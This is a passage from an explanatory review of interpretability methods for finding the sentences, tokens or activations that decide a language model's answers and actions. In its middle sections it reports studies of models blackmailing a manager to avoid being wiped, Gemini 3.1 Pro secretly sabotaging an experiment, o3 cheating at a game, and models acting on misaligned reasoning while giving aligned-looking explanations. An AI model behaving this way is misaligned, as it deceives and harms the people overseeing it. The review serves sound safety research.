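The paper also describes a way to reduce the number of rollouts needed. Because most of a curve is flat or drifts slowly, neighbouring points measure nearly the same probability, and we can pool their rollouts. The method first looks for breaks in the curve, then averages within each segment. When Bigelow and colleagues tested every fourth token, this smoothing helped as much as running 5 times as many rollouts if they had 5 per point, and 3.3 times as many if they had 30. It gave no benefit with 100 per point.

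Smoothing helps least at the forks. It improved the estimates around jumps of at least 0.10, but not around jumps of at least 0.15. For jumps of 0.20 or more, which occurred in only 21 questions, it did slightly worse than the raw data. If the method misses a break or puts it in the wrong place, it averages points from before and after the jump. The intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time were also too narrow, and contained it only 48–64% of the time.

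Testing fewer points causes a similar problem. With 30 rollouts per point, the average error near forks more than doubled when the gap between tested points widened from 4 tokens to 16, and with gaps of 32 or more the forks had in effect disappeared. A scan that uses little compute can estimate the overall curve well and still miss the moments the developer is looking for.

### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, built an allowance for noise into their definition. A cliff token is one at which the estimated chance of a correct answer falls by more than

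$$0.1 + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{t-1}(1-\hat{p}_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts at each point. With their 64 rollouts, the drop has to exceed a figure between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the two probabilities. They analysed one answer per problem from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, on 230 problems from three mathematics benchmarks: GSM1K, MATH500 and AIME 2025. In these 1,610 answers they found 709 cliff tokens. In one, Llama 3.1-8B was breaking 1,092 into prime factors and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, after which it rarely reached the right answer.

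To test whether cliffs affect the result, the researchers took the incorrect answers that contained a cliff and drew new rollouts from just before and just after the first one. With Llama 3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of rollouts from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it. Averaged over the 231 incorrect answers from GSM1K and MATH500, the gap was about 24 percentage points. Because these rollouts are separate from those used to find the cliffs, the gap cannot come from selecting unlucky estimates.

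Ko and colleagues also stress that when they restarted 64 times from before the cliff, at least one attempt always succeeded. This is much weaker evidence, because the definition of a cliff almost guarantees it. A token can be a cliff only if the estimated chance of success before it was at least 0.18, and at those odds 64 attempts will practically never all fail.

A model can still recover after a cliff, and 32% of the answers that contained one ended correctly. In an AIME problem, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It then wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 0.80. The wrong number it corrected was at neither cliff. Earlier researchers had looked for the point where an answer is beyond rescue, which they took to be the token at which the chance of success reaches zero and stays below 0.05.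 Restarting before the first cliff saved more answers than restarting before that token in 18 of 19 comparisons.

### Three types of cliff

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types, according to how likely the model was to write the token. At a deterministic cliff, the token had a probability above 0.99. At an uncertain cliff, it was the most likely token, but others had a real chance. At a sampled-off cliff, the random draw picked a token that was not the most likely one. The last column of the table shows the drop in the chance of success on MATH500, which they remeasured with new rollouts.

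| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Drop with new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 34% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% | 19% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 42% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22% | 25% | 53% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17% | 25% | 55% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 9% | 29% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 45% | 30% | 21% | 0.09 |

Deterministic cliffs conflict with the averaging rule. If the model writes a token with probability $a$, the chance of success just before it is

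$$p_{t-1} = a\,p_t + (1-a)\,q$$

where $p_t$ is the chance after this token and $q$ is the average chance after all the others. The drop is therefore $p_{t-1} - p_t = (1-a)(q - p_t)$, which can't be more than $1-a$. For a token with a probability of 0.99, that is at most 0.01, yet the definition requires a drop of at least 0.18. The drops measured at deterministic cliffs must come from sampling noise, or from some difference in how the software restarts the model, because the token itself cannot have caused them.

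The rest of the data fits this explanation. If every cliff were as large as it first appeared, the average drop measured with new rollouts would be at least 0.18. The average was below that for the four models with the highest share of deterministic cliffs and above it for the other three. Ko and colleagues also trained three models to avoid their cliff tokens, and training on deterministic cliffs helped less than training on the other types. They suggest that training cannot easily change a choice the model makes with near certainty, but there may also have been nothing to correct.

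The shares in the table imply that about 207 of the 709 cliffs were deterministic. Noise should also affect other tokens, and if it does so at the same rate, around 290 of the cliffs, or roughly two in five, were false. Ko and colleagues found that larger models in the same family have a higher share of deterministic cliffs, and conclude that scaling shifts errors from chance to certainty. A simpler possible explanation is that larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false ones make up a larger share.

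The evidence for sampled-off cliffs is much better. Sampled-off tokens make up 3–5% of the tokens the models wrote but 18–62% of their cliffs, a difference that noise could not explain. The averaging rule also leaves the most room for a large drop at these tokens, because the model had a good chance of writing something else. A quick first check on any claim that a token was decisive is therefore how likely the model was to write it. If the model was almost certain to write it, the decision must lie earlier in the text.

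The number of cliffs depends heavily on the threshold. When Ko and colleagues raised the 0.1 in their formula to 0.2, the count fell from 709 to 202, and at 0.4 it fell to 80. They also tried comparing points four tokens apart, which found 41% of the original cliffs. They attribute the misses to recoveries between the two points. False cliffs would also produce misses, since an unlucky estimate matters only if it falls on one of the points being compared. A natural way to catch false cliffs is to retest each candidate with new rollouts after the first scan, as they did for the first cliff in each incorrect answer.

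### Cost

For a text of $T$ tokens with $N$ rollouts at each token, a full scan generates about $NT^2/2$ tokens, because the average rollout is about half as long as the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the number of tokens generated. Scanning an average chain from *Thought Anchors* with 100 rollouts at each position would take about 885 million tokens if we tested every token, and about 30 million if we tested every sentence. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of GPU time, even though they stopped testing an answer once its chance of success had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

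This method takes so much computation that a developer could use it to investigate a serious failure afterwards, but not to scan everything a model writes. Testing only where the model was unsure of its next token would save many rollouts, because the averaging rule excludes large jumps elsewhere. But it would not reduce the computation needed to find every fork, because between a fifth and a third of the tokens in these answers were the model's first choice but less than 99% certain, and most of them changed nothing. A live monitor would need a signal that takes much less computation than rollouts, perhaps from the network's internal values.

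### Which models and tasks?

Most of these experiments used small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers need to restart a model from any point in its own text, which is easiest with a model they can run themselves. The main exceptions are the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models in the AIME study, GPT-3.5 in the original work on forking paths, and GPT-4o in the Phi-4 example. The texts were short by current standards. *Forking Fast* limited continuations to 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other.

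The choice of problems makes forks look more common than they are. Bogdan and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and Abdin and colleagues used a range of 20–80%, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard problems. When Llama 3.2-1B attempted the 30 problems from AIME 2025, its chance of success never reached 0.05 on any of them, so it could not fall far enough to count as a cliff.

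None of the experiments measured how often a model took a harmful action, which may be much rarer than a wrong answer. Suppose a sentence raises the probability of a harmful action tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If a developer runs 100 rollouts from before the sentence, they will probably contain no harmful action, and 100 rollouts from after it will contain none more than a third of the time. The developer would need about 2,500 rollouts from that point alone to estimate a probability of 1 in 100 with a standard error of 0.002.

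## Do the reasons a model writes cause the harmful act?

Models often write what looks like an explanation before doing something harmful. In one test, models wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" and then blackmailed the manager who was about to shut them down. To check whether a wish to survive led to the blackmail, as most readers would conclude, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, removed such sentences and let the models continue.

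### A staged blackmail

In the test, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email for a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, that only the new technology chief can do this, and that he is having an affair. The session starts seven minutes before the deadline, and everyone who could overrule him is out of reach. Macar and colleagues adapted the scenario from a 2025 study in which Anthropic deliberately left models no harmless way to achieve their goals. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals", so the model is likely to mention survival whatever it does next.

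The researchers took 20 chains of thought from each of four open reasoning models and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each response was blackmail and to sort the sentences by function, such as discussing self-preservation, identifying leverage ("he is having an affair") or setting out a plan.

### Ideas that come back

The team first used counterfactual importance, the measure from *Thought Anchors* that compares a sentence with a sufficiently different replacement. It gave all types of sentences similar scores because the idea in a replaced sentence can return later in the text. Rollouts with the original sentence and rollouts with the replacement then both contain the idea.

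Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blackmails 90% of the time after writing a plan to do so. If we replace the plan with other text, the model soon writes the plan anyway in 80% of rollouts, and blackmails in 90% of those. In the other 20%, it never returns to the plan and blackmails only 10% of the time. The overall blackmail rate falls only from 90% to 74%, so the plan seems to matter little, even though the model rarely blackmails without it.

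Macar and colleagues therefore measured how hard it is to keep an idea out of the text, which they call its resilience:

1. Redraw the sentence and let the model write on.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, the idea has come back, so redraw again from that point.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears. The resilience score is the number of redraws the idea survived.

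They also defined a stricter version of importance, which uses only rollouts where the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The symbols are the same as for counterfactual importance, except that $T_j$ stands for every sentence from the replacement onwards, and $A$ is the model's final action. In the invented example, the simpler measure gives 0.10 and the stricter one gives 1.76.

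### Survival talk had almost no effect

Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four redraws, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that blackmails half the time, that is a change of two to four percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero at any one sentence with 100 rollouts. Sentences that set out plans or identified leverage were harder to remove and had larger effects.

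The larger effects may be partly exaggerated. A model that has just thought of a harmless way out has less reason to plan blackmail, so keeping only the rollouts without a plan partly selects those that were already heading away from blackmail. The measure also leaves fewer rollouts to analyze. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness even in the simpler filter.

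Two other problems might explain why self-preservation had almost no effect, which the first two would not. The team judged similarity much as in *Thought Anchors*, so "I can't let them wipe me" might not count as a return of "My primary goal is survival", and the idea would remain in other words. The measure also leaves earlier text unchanged, so removing a third mention of survival may do nothing if the model has already written about it twice.

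Macar and colleagues ran a second test that avoids the similarity problem. They inserted self-preservation statements at various points instead of removing them, and the blackmail rate again barely changed. The labelling rules also make the result more convincing, because a plan that stressed survival counted as self-preservation, which should have made that category look more important.

### Text the model would not have written

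The researchers also compared four sources of inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested another approach. They wrote some by hand, took some from another model, and took some from the same model in a different context. These three sources are off-policy, because the model was unlikely to write those words at that point. For the fourth, on-policy source, they resampled the model at that point until it wrote a sentence of the desired kind.

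The off-policy sentences had small, inconsistent effects on blackmail, while the on-policy ones had larger effects in a consistent direction. Macar and colleagues think the models treat text they didn't write as mistaken or irrelevant, and ignore or overwrite it. In one example, the model had noted that only the technology chief could start the wipe. The researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on to discuss his keycard without addressing the doubt. Even sentences that an AI agent composed to be likely, using the model's token probabilities, had less effect than resampling, so a sentence seems to need to fit its context as well as be probable word by word.

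Earlier researchers who inserted handwritten text may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on their reasoning. The same caution applies to the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a sentence falsely announcing an error hardly changed a model's success at mathematics. The model may have recovered because it doesn't depend much on any one sentence, or because it didn't treat that sentence as its own.

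The difference is less clear in mathematics. When Macar and colleagues repeated the comparison on competition problems, handwritten sentences changed the model's approach in 65% of cases and resampled ones in 55%, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger effect on average. Inserted text can also influence a model's actions without the model reporting that influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used artificial, clearly misaligned reasoning and found that models could act on it while giving explanations that appeared aligned.

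On-policy changes can test only what the model might plausibly write. If the model never raises an ethical objection at a given point in a run, resampling cannot show what effect an objection there would have had.

### When there is no decisive sentence

Sometimes the chain of thought leaves out the real reason. *Thought Branches* includes a test of this with a 14-billion-parameter model and 40 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The team chose cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor, and then looked for the point at which the hint took effect:

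1. Take the first sentence of the reasoning the model wrote with the hint.
2. Place it after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish.
3. Record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

The prompt no longer contains the hint, so any remaining influence must come through the transplanted text. The share of hinted answers rose gradually as the text got longer, with no single turning point. The model also wrote "Wait", a common start to a correction, 30% less often when it had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning in a slightly biased way throughout, not hiding a decision it had already made.

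An independent blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gives figures for 28 of these questions. The 14-billion-parameter model picked the hinted answer 30% of the time with none of the text and 99% with all of it. If a chain of 30 sentences produced that rise in equal steps, each sentence would add 2.3 percentage points. A scan for forking points that used 100 rollouts per point would miss steps that small because of sampling noise. More rollouts would reveal the steps, but none would be decisive, which leaves the hint in the prompt as the cause a developer can act on.

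A smooth average could hide sharp jumps, because if each of 40 chains jumped once in a different place, their average would also rise gradually. Du and colleagues looked at individual chains, though on mathematics problems without hints. They called a rise sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it. When a small model with its reasoning mode on reached a wrong answer, the rise was gradual in 59% of cases and sudden in 24%. With the reasoning mode off, sudden rises were slightly more common than gradual ones. A substantial minority of wrong answers therefore have a decisive step, though many do not.

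Du and colleagues also ran a hint experiment in which the hint stayed in the prompt. They gave the model 100 descriptions of personal disputes in which most readers had blamed the author, and added a hint that the author was not to blame. The model said the author was not to blame 95% of the time with the hint, compared with 37% without it. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that made a lasting difference of 0.1 or more to the probability of the final answer, compared with only 15% with the hint. When the hint was present, that probability was typically close to 1 before the reasoning began and stayed there.

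This fits with the gradual rise in the transplant experiment. A hint in the prompt can determine the answer by itself, but once the hint is gone, it can influence the answer only through the reasoning, and each sentence of the reasoning adds a little of that influence.

The blog post repeated the transplant with two smaller models, again using text written by the larger one. Hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a model derived from the same parent, and from 31% to 77% in one from a different family. But transplanting the larger model's *correct* reasoning had almost as strong an effect in the other direction. The small models seem to follow whatever argument they receive, so a gradual rise alone is not a sign of a hidden hint. The post also found that the 47 problems in the original data included only 38 different questions.

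Macar and colleagues found a similar spread of small effects when a model screened eight job applicants' CVs, with each candidate's apparent race and sex varied. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted statistically for 77.5% of the gap in its decisions, although the result was significant for only five of the CVs. The sentences they listed as having the strongest effects each changed the chance of an interview by at most 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but redrawing it had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

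### Can readers tell which sentences matter?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people can pick out the important sentences in a chain of thought without running experiments. They used 30 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 easy school mathematics problems. To find what caused a chosen sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model rewrite the chosen sentence at temperature zero. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

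They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions based on these results. Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the later one, and showed what the model wrote when that sentence was removed. Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a technical education or familiarity with such texts. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

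The correct answers were often sentences that a reader would skip. For example, in a problem about a man who runs sprints, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and not on the one that stated the sprints' length.

The result is limited evidence about outcomes, because the models solved all of these problems and deleting the "Hmm" only changed what they wrote next. Deleting a sentence while keeping everything after it fixed is also an off-policy change, and at temperature zero a tiny difference in probability can switch the model to another sentence. People may still be able to recognise the step that leads to a wrong answer or a harmful act. They scored 38% on DeepSeek's texts but 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance, so readers of Qwen's reasoning were picking plausible sentences that had no effect.

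Du and colleagues avoid most of these objections by measuring each step's effect on the final answer with ordinary rollouts. Their judges were language models rather than people, and also did badly. In one chain on a geometry problem, the model checked for an error twice, in nearly the same words. The first check had no effect, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

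Training helped the judges find the decisive steps in reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues trained models for this task and checked the 0.5% of steps the models ranked highest. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of those steps were decisive, compared with only 8–16% in chains that ended correctly. The judges may have found wrong answers easier because many of the decisive steps there stated the final answer.

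### A sentence's effect and a model's motive

In the blackmail study, *stating* a motive of self-preservation made little difference, but the models may still have had one. Every rollout began with the same prompt, in which Alex is about to be wiped. If that prompt gave a model a motive before it wrote anything, redrawing a sentence would leave the motive in place. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their result is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs.

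*Model Incrimination* recommends reading the chain of thought for possible motives, then testing each one by changing the situation that would give rise to it. Aditya and Gerson did this with Kimi K2.5, an open model, which they asked to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added an unrequested warning to the email.

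| Change to the situation | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance replaced with routine content | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | About 3% |

Removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. But ethics cannot be the whole explanation, because how often the model warned each recipient roughly followed how much money that recipient had at stake. It warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. A weakness of this method is that deleting the ethical passages also changes other things, such as how serious the file seems overall.

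Gerson and Aditya also resampled closed models, which don't let outsiders restart them in the middle of their reasoning, so they redrew whole actions instead. They tested OpenAI's o3 in a game it could hardly win without buying a hint or cheating. Trying to read the opponent's code made o3 more likely to cheat, even though the attempt failed and returned only an error message. GPT-5 did not show this effect. With four runs and 20 rollouts per point, the evidence is moderate at best, and the researchers claim only to have found which action mattered, not the motive behind it.

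No one seems to have published a repeat of the sentence-by-sentence blackmail experiment on a current frontier model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour in its own models, so there may now be too little of it to study this way. But they found new failures elsewhere. In 11 of 20 runs in a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. In one of these runs, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, and that the key was "to intervene subtly". This stated plan looks like it led to the sabotage, but testing that would require resampling the sentence and keeping the idea from coming back. Lynch and colleagues treat such passages cautiously and also compare them with the model's behaviour in similar scenarios.

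A motive might also influence what a model does without appearing in its text. The Decoder reports that Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. In a similar shutdown scenario, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Amplifying the pattern for despair raised that rate, and amplifying the one for calm lowered it.

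## Can the decision lie inside the network rather than in its words?

Anthropic changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail without editing its text. Searching a model's sentences may therefore never reveal the cause of a harmful act, or may reveal it only where the decision appears in the text.

Before a model writes a token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. In each layer, units called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains thousands of simple units called neurons, then processes each position separately. The last layer's activations at the final position determine the probabilities for the next token.

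### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with their values from another run and measure how the output changes. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used it to study how an open model with one billion parameters, pythia-1b, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The key to the cabinet" the model should write "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should write "are". The basic experiment has five steps:

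1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, here a singular or plural subject.
2. Run the model on the plural sentence and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the singular sentence, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved value from the plural sentence.
4. Compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from an unaltered run.
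5. Repeat with other components and average over many pairs of sentences.

Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference as $G$, the natural logarithm of the probability of the verb that fits the original sentence divided by the probability of the other verb. The average was +3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their partners, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. When they patched a single head near the end of the network, $G$ fell from +3.48 to −1.25. The model now preferred "are" although the sentence still said "key". They define sufficiency as the share of the full swing that the patch produces:

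$$\frac{3.48 - (-1.25)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 68\%$$

To test whether the head was also necessary, they replaced its output with its average over many sentences, which removes the information about number. $G$ fell by 67% to +1.15. When they tested the head together with 18 neurons, the scores rose to 83% for sufficiency and 78% for necessity.

Ten of the neurons process the noun's grammatical number at the noun's position, the head carries the result to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons then adjust the probabilities of the verbs. The position that holds the number therefore depends on the stage of the computation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, likewise found that patching at the subject noun had its strong effect in the early layers.

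### Necessary and sufficient

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different answers. To test necessity, we take a run that shows the behaviour and corrupt one component with a value from a run that doesn't. To test sufficiency, we take the run without the behaviour and restore one component. Suppose two components feed into the output:

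| How they combine | Corrupt one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | Behaviour stops | No change |
| Either is enough | No change | Behaviour returns |

The top row corresponds to the house so wet that it takes two fires to burn it, and the bottom row to the ordinary house with a fire on each side. Anyone who tests only for necessity will miss both members of a redundant pair, just as the but-for test misses both fires at the ordinary house. Some networks do have this kind of redundancy, with backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the main one.

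A component can also be "sufficient" to restore an output even though the decision was made earlier. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already contains the result of the earlier steps. The neuron is like the tool call in the refund case, which only carried out an earlier decision.

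### Which components carry harmful output?

Causal mediation analysis asks how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied it to six open Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed by a few words, such as a tutorial on making a bomb and a tutorial on making a book. They then copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and computed the indirect effect of each component $M$:

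$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert$$

Each $P$ is the set of next-token probabilities, and the distance between two sets is the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2. A positive effect means the patch moved the output towards the harmless run.

The positive effects were in the MLP blocks of late layers. Most attention blocks had effects near zero, and patching the final layer had a negative effect.

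| Model | Effect in late MLP blocks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | About 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | About 0.01 |

The largest of these is only an eighth of the maximum. Effects for small groups of neurons were on the order of 0.0001. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLP blocks are the main cause of harmful compliance, with the final layer acting as a gate.

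The evidence doesn't establish this. A bomb and a book differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, so a component that only distinguishes the topics would also show an effect. Patching between two harmless topics would show how much of the effect comes from the change of topic. The measure also covers only the next token, which may be a poor guide to whether the full answer would be harmful. In the bomb example, the most likely token was "calor" before patching and "shelter" after patching at the layer with the largest effect. Neither looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

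The results for whole layers are even odder. If the two prompts line up token by token, replacing every activation at one layer with those from the harmless run gives the later layers the same input as in that run, so the output must match too. The effect should therefore be equally large and positive at every layer, yet Ganguli and Moraffah report values near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last. Either the prompts did not line up or the software replaced something other than what the paper describes. A defence that pushed late layers towards "harmless" improved results by only about 4%.

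### Does the answer pass through the written reasoning?

Patching can also test whether a model uses its chain of thought. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compared a prompt that included reasoning with one that left it out, and took two measurements at each layer:

- The CoT drop is the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer when activations from the prompt without reasoning replace those at the reasoning tokens.
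- The control drop is the fall after the same replacement at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

They combine the two in the CoT Mediation Index:

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; d_{\text{CoT}} - d_{\text{control}})}{d_{\text{CoT}} + d_{\text{control}}}$$

The index (CMI) is defined as 0 if both drops are tiny, and the bypass is $1 - \text{CMI}$. Drops of 0.3 and 0.1 give an index of 0.5, but so do drops of 0.003 and 0.001, so the index doesn't measure how much the reasoning mattered.

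On 20 general-knowledge questions, Phi-mini-MoE-instruct had the highest average index across layers, 0.123, and Qwen3-4B had an average of zero. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while phi-4, nearly four times its size, scored 0.0065. In most models, the influence was confined to a few layers. On 20 school mathematics problems, DialoGPT-large, an older chat model, scored zero on five, and its highest score was 0.87. On ten questions about common misconceptions, the index was almost always zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models can produce plausible reasoning while depending on it very little.

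The idea is good, but these results only weakly support that conclusion. The reasoning came from the datasets, not from the models. The prompts about misconceptions contained only "Let's think step by step" followed by an answer, so there was no reasoning to bypass. A low index can also mean that an earlier layer had already copied the useful information from the reasoning to other positions, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge.

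High scores are doubtful too. Both prompts begin with the same question. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so those over the question are identical in the two runs, and swapping them has no effect. A control that includes those positions will therefore have too small an effect, which raises the index.

### Answers that can be read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and let them write their own reasoning. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways. They used a probe (a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations), forced the model to answer at once, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

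On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model that read the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text-reading model rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so a considerable gap remained even on hard questions.

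In one response, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe kept predicting the same answer with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". In another response, about the output of a line of Python, the probe favoured the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction then both switched to a different answer. The researchers found that such changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the text tended to change after the prediction, while for GPT-OSS it tended to change first.

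Probes can also predict a model's actions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two smaller models would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes already scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the prompt lists the available tools, so a probe may partly be detecting whether one of them suits the request. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning just over 80% of the time, so it changed in nearly 20% of runs.

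Other tasks show no early answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end. Li, Yang and colleagues compared nine models on seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) and found that the timing of the internal answer depended more on the benchmark than on the model.

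### Is a readable answer a decision?

A probe that seems to read a model's decision may instead be picking up the next word. When a model reasons about several candidates, its activations just before it names one must contain what it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, looked at the moment before a model first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B on an artificial logic task, the first probe was right 97% of the time (23% by guessing) and the second 22% (19% by guessing). With another model on MMLU, however, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. These results are a reason to check each probe, but picking up the next word cannot explain answers that are readable before the reasoning starts.

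Even if a model does lean toward an answer early, that may not settle the outcome. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions. On questions about anachronisms, the probes scored at least 0.988. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed few answers on this task, which suggests the models didn't need it. But when the researchers substituted a misleading argument, more than half of each model's answers changed, so the early answer behaved like a default that contrary text could override.

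To test whether the readable signal had any effect, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer. This flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions in the same way at their strongest settings. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control. The altered model set the volume to 100 and wrote a justification. Both teams kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so they showed that activations of this kind can change a decision, but not that the activations present before the first word determined it in ordinary runs.

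### Where was the decision made?

If an answer can be read from the activations before the text states it, the decision may have been made before the sentence that states it, and a reviewer who reads the text can easily place it too late. Resampling is less prone to this error because the activations at any point are computed from the text so far without any random draw, so rollouts from that point already reflect any decision the network has made. If the refund agent had already decided to pay before it wrote its decision, nearly all rollouts from before that sentence would have ended in a refund, and the outcome probability could not have jumped from 0.10 to 0.85.

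Resampling doesn't explain why the agent had a 10% chance of paying. Without the planted instruction, the chance was 0.1%. The increase arose inside the network as it processed the customer's message, before the agent had written anything. Patching might show which components the increase depended on.

Suppose, with different invented numbers, that the agent has an 80% chance of paying the refund before it writes anything, and that its first sentence always settles the outcome. In four runs out of five, it announces a refund and the probability rises from 0.80 to 1. That may be the largest jump in the run, even though the probability was already high. In the fifth run, it announces a refusal and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0. The forking point is where chance settled the outcome, but the agent's leaning toward a refund set the odds earlier, so an accurate probe would have given the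 same early reading in all five runs.

### What each method can support

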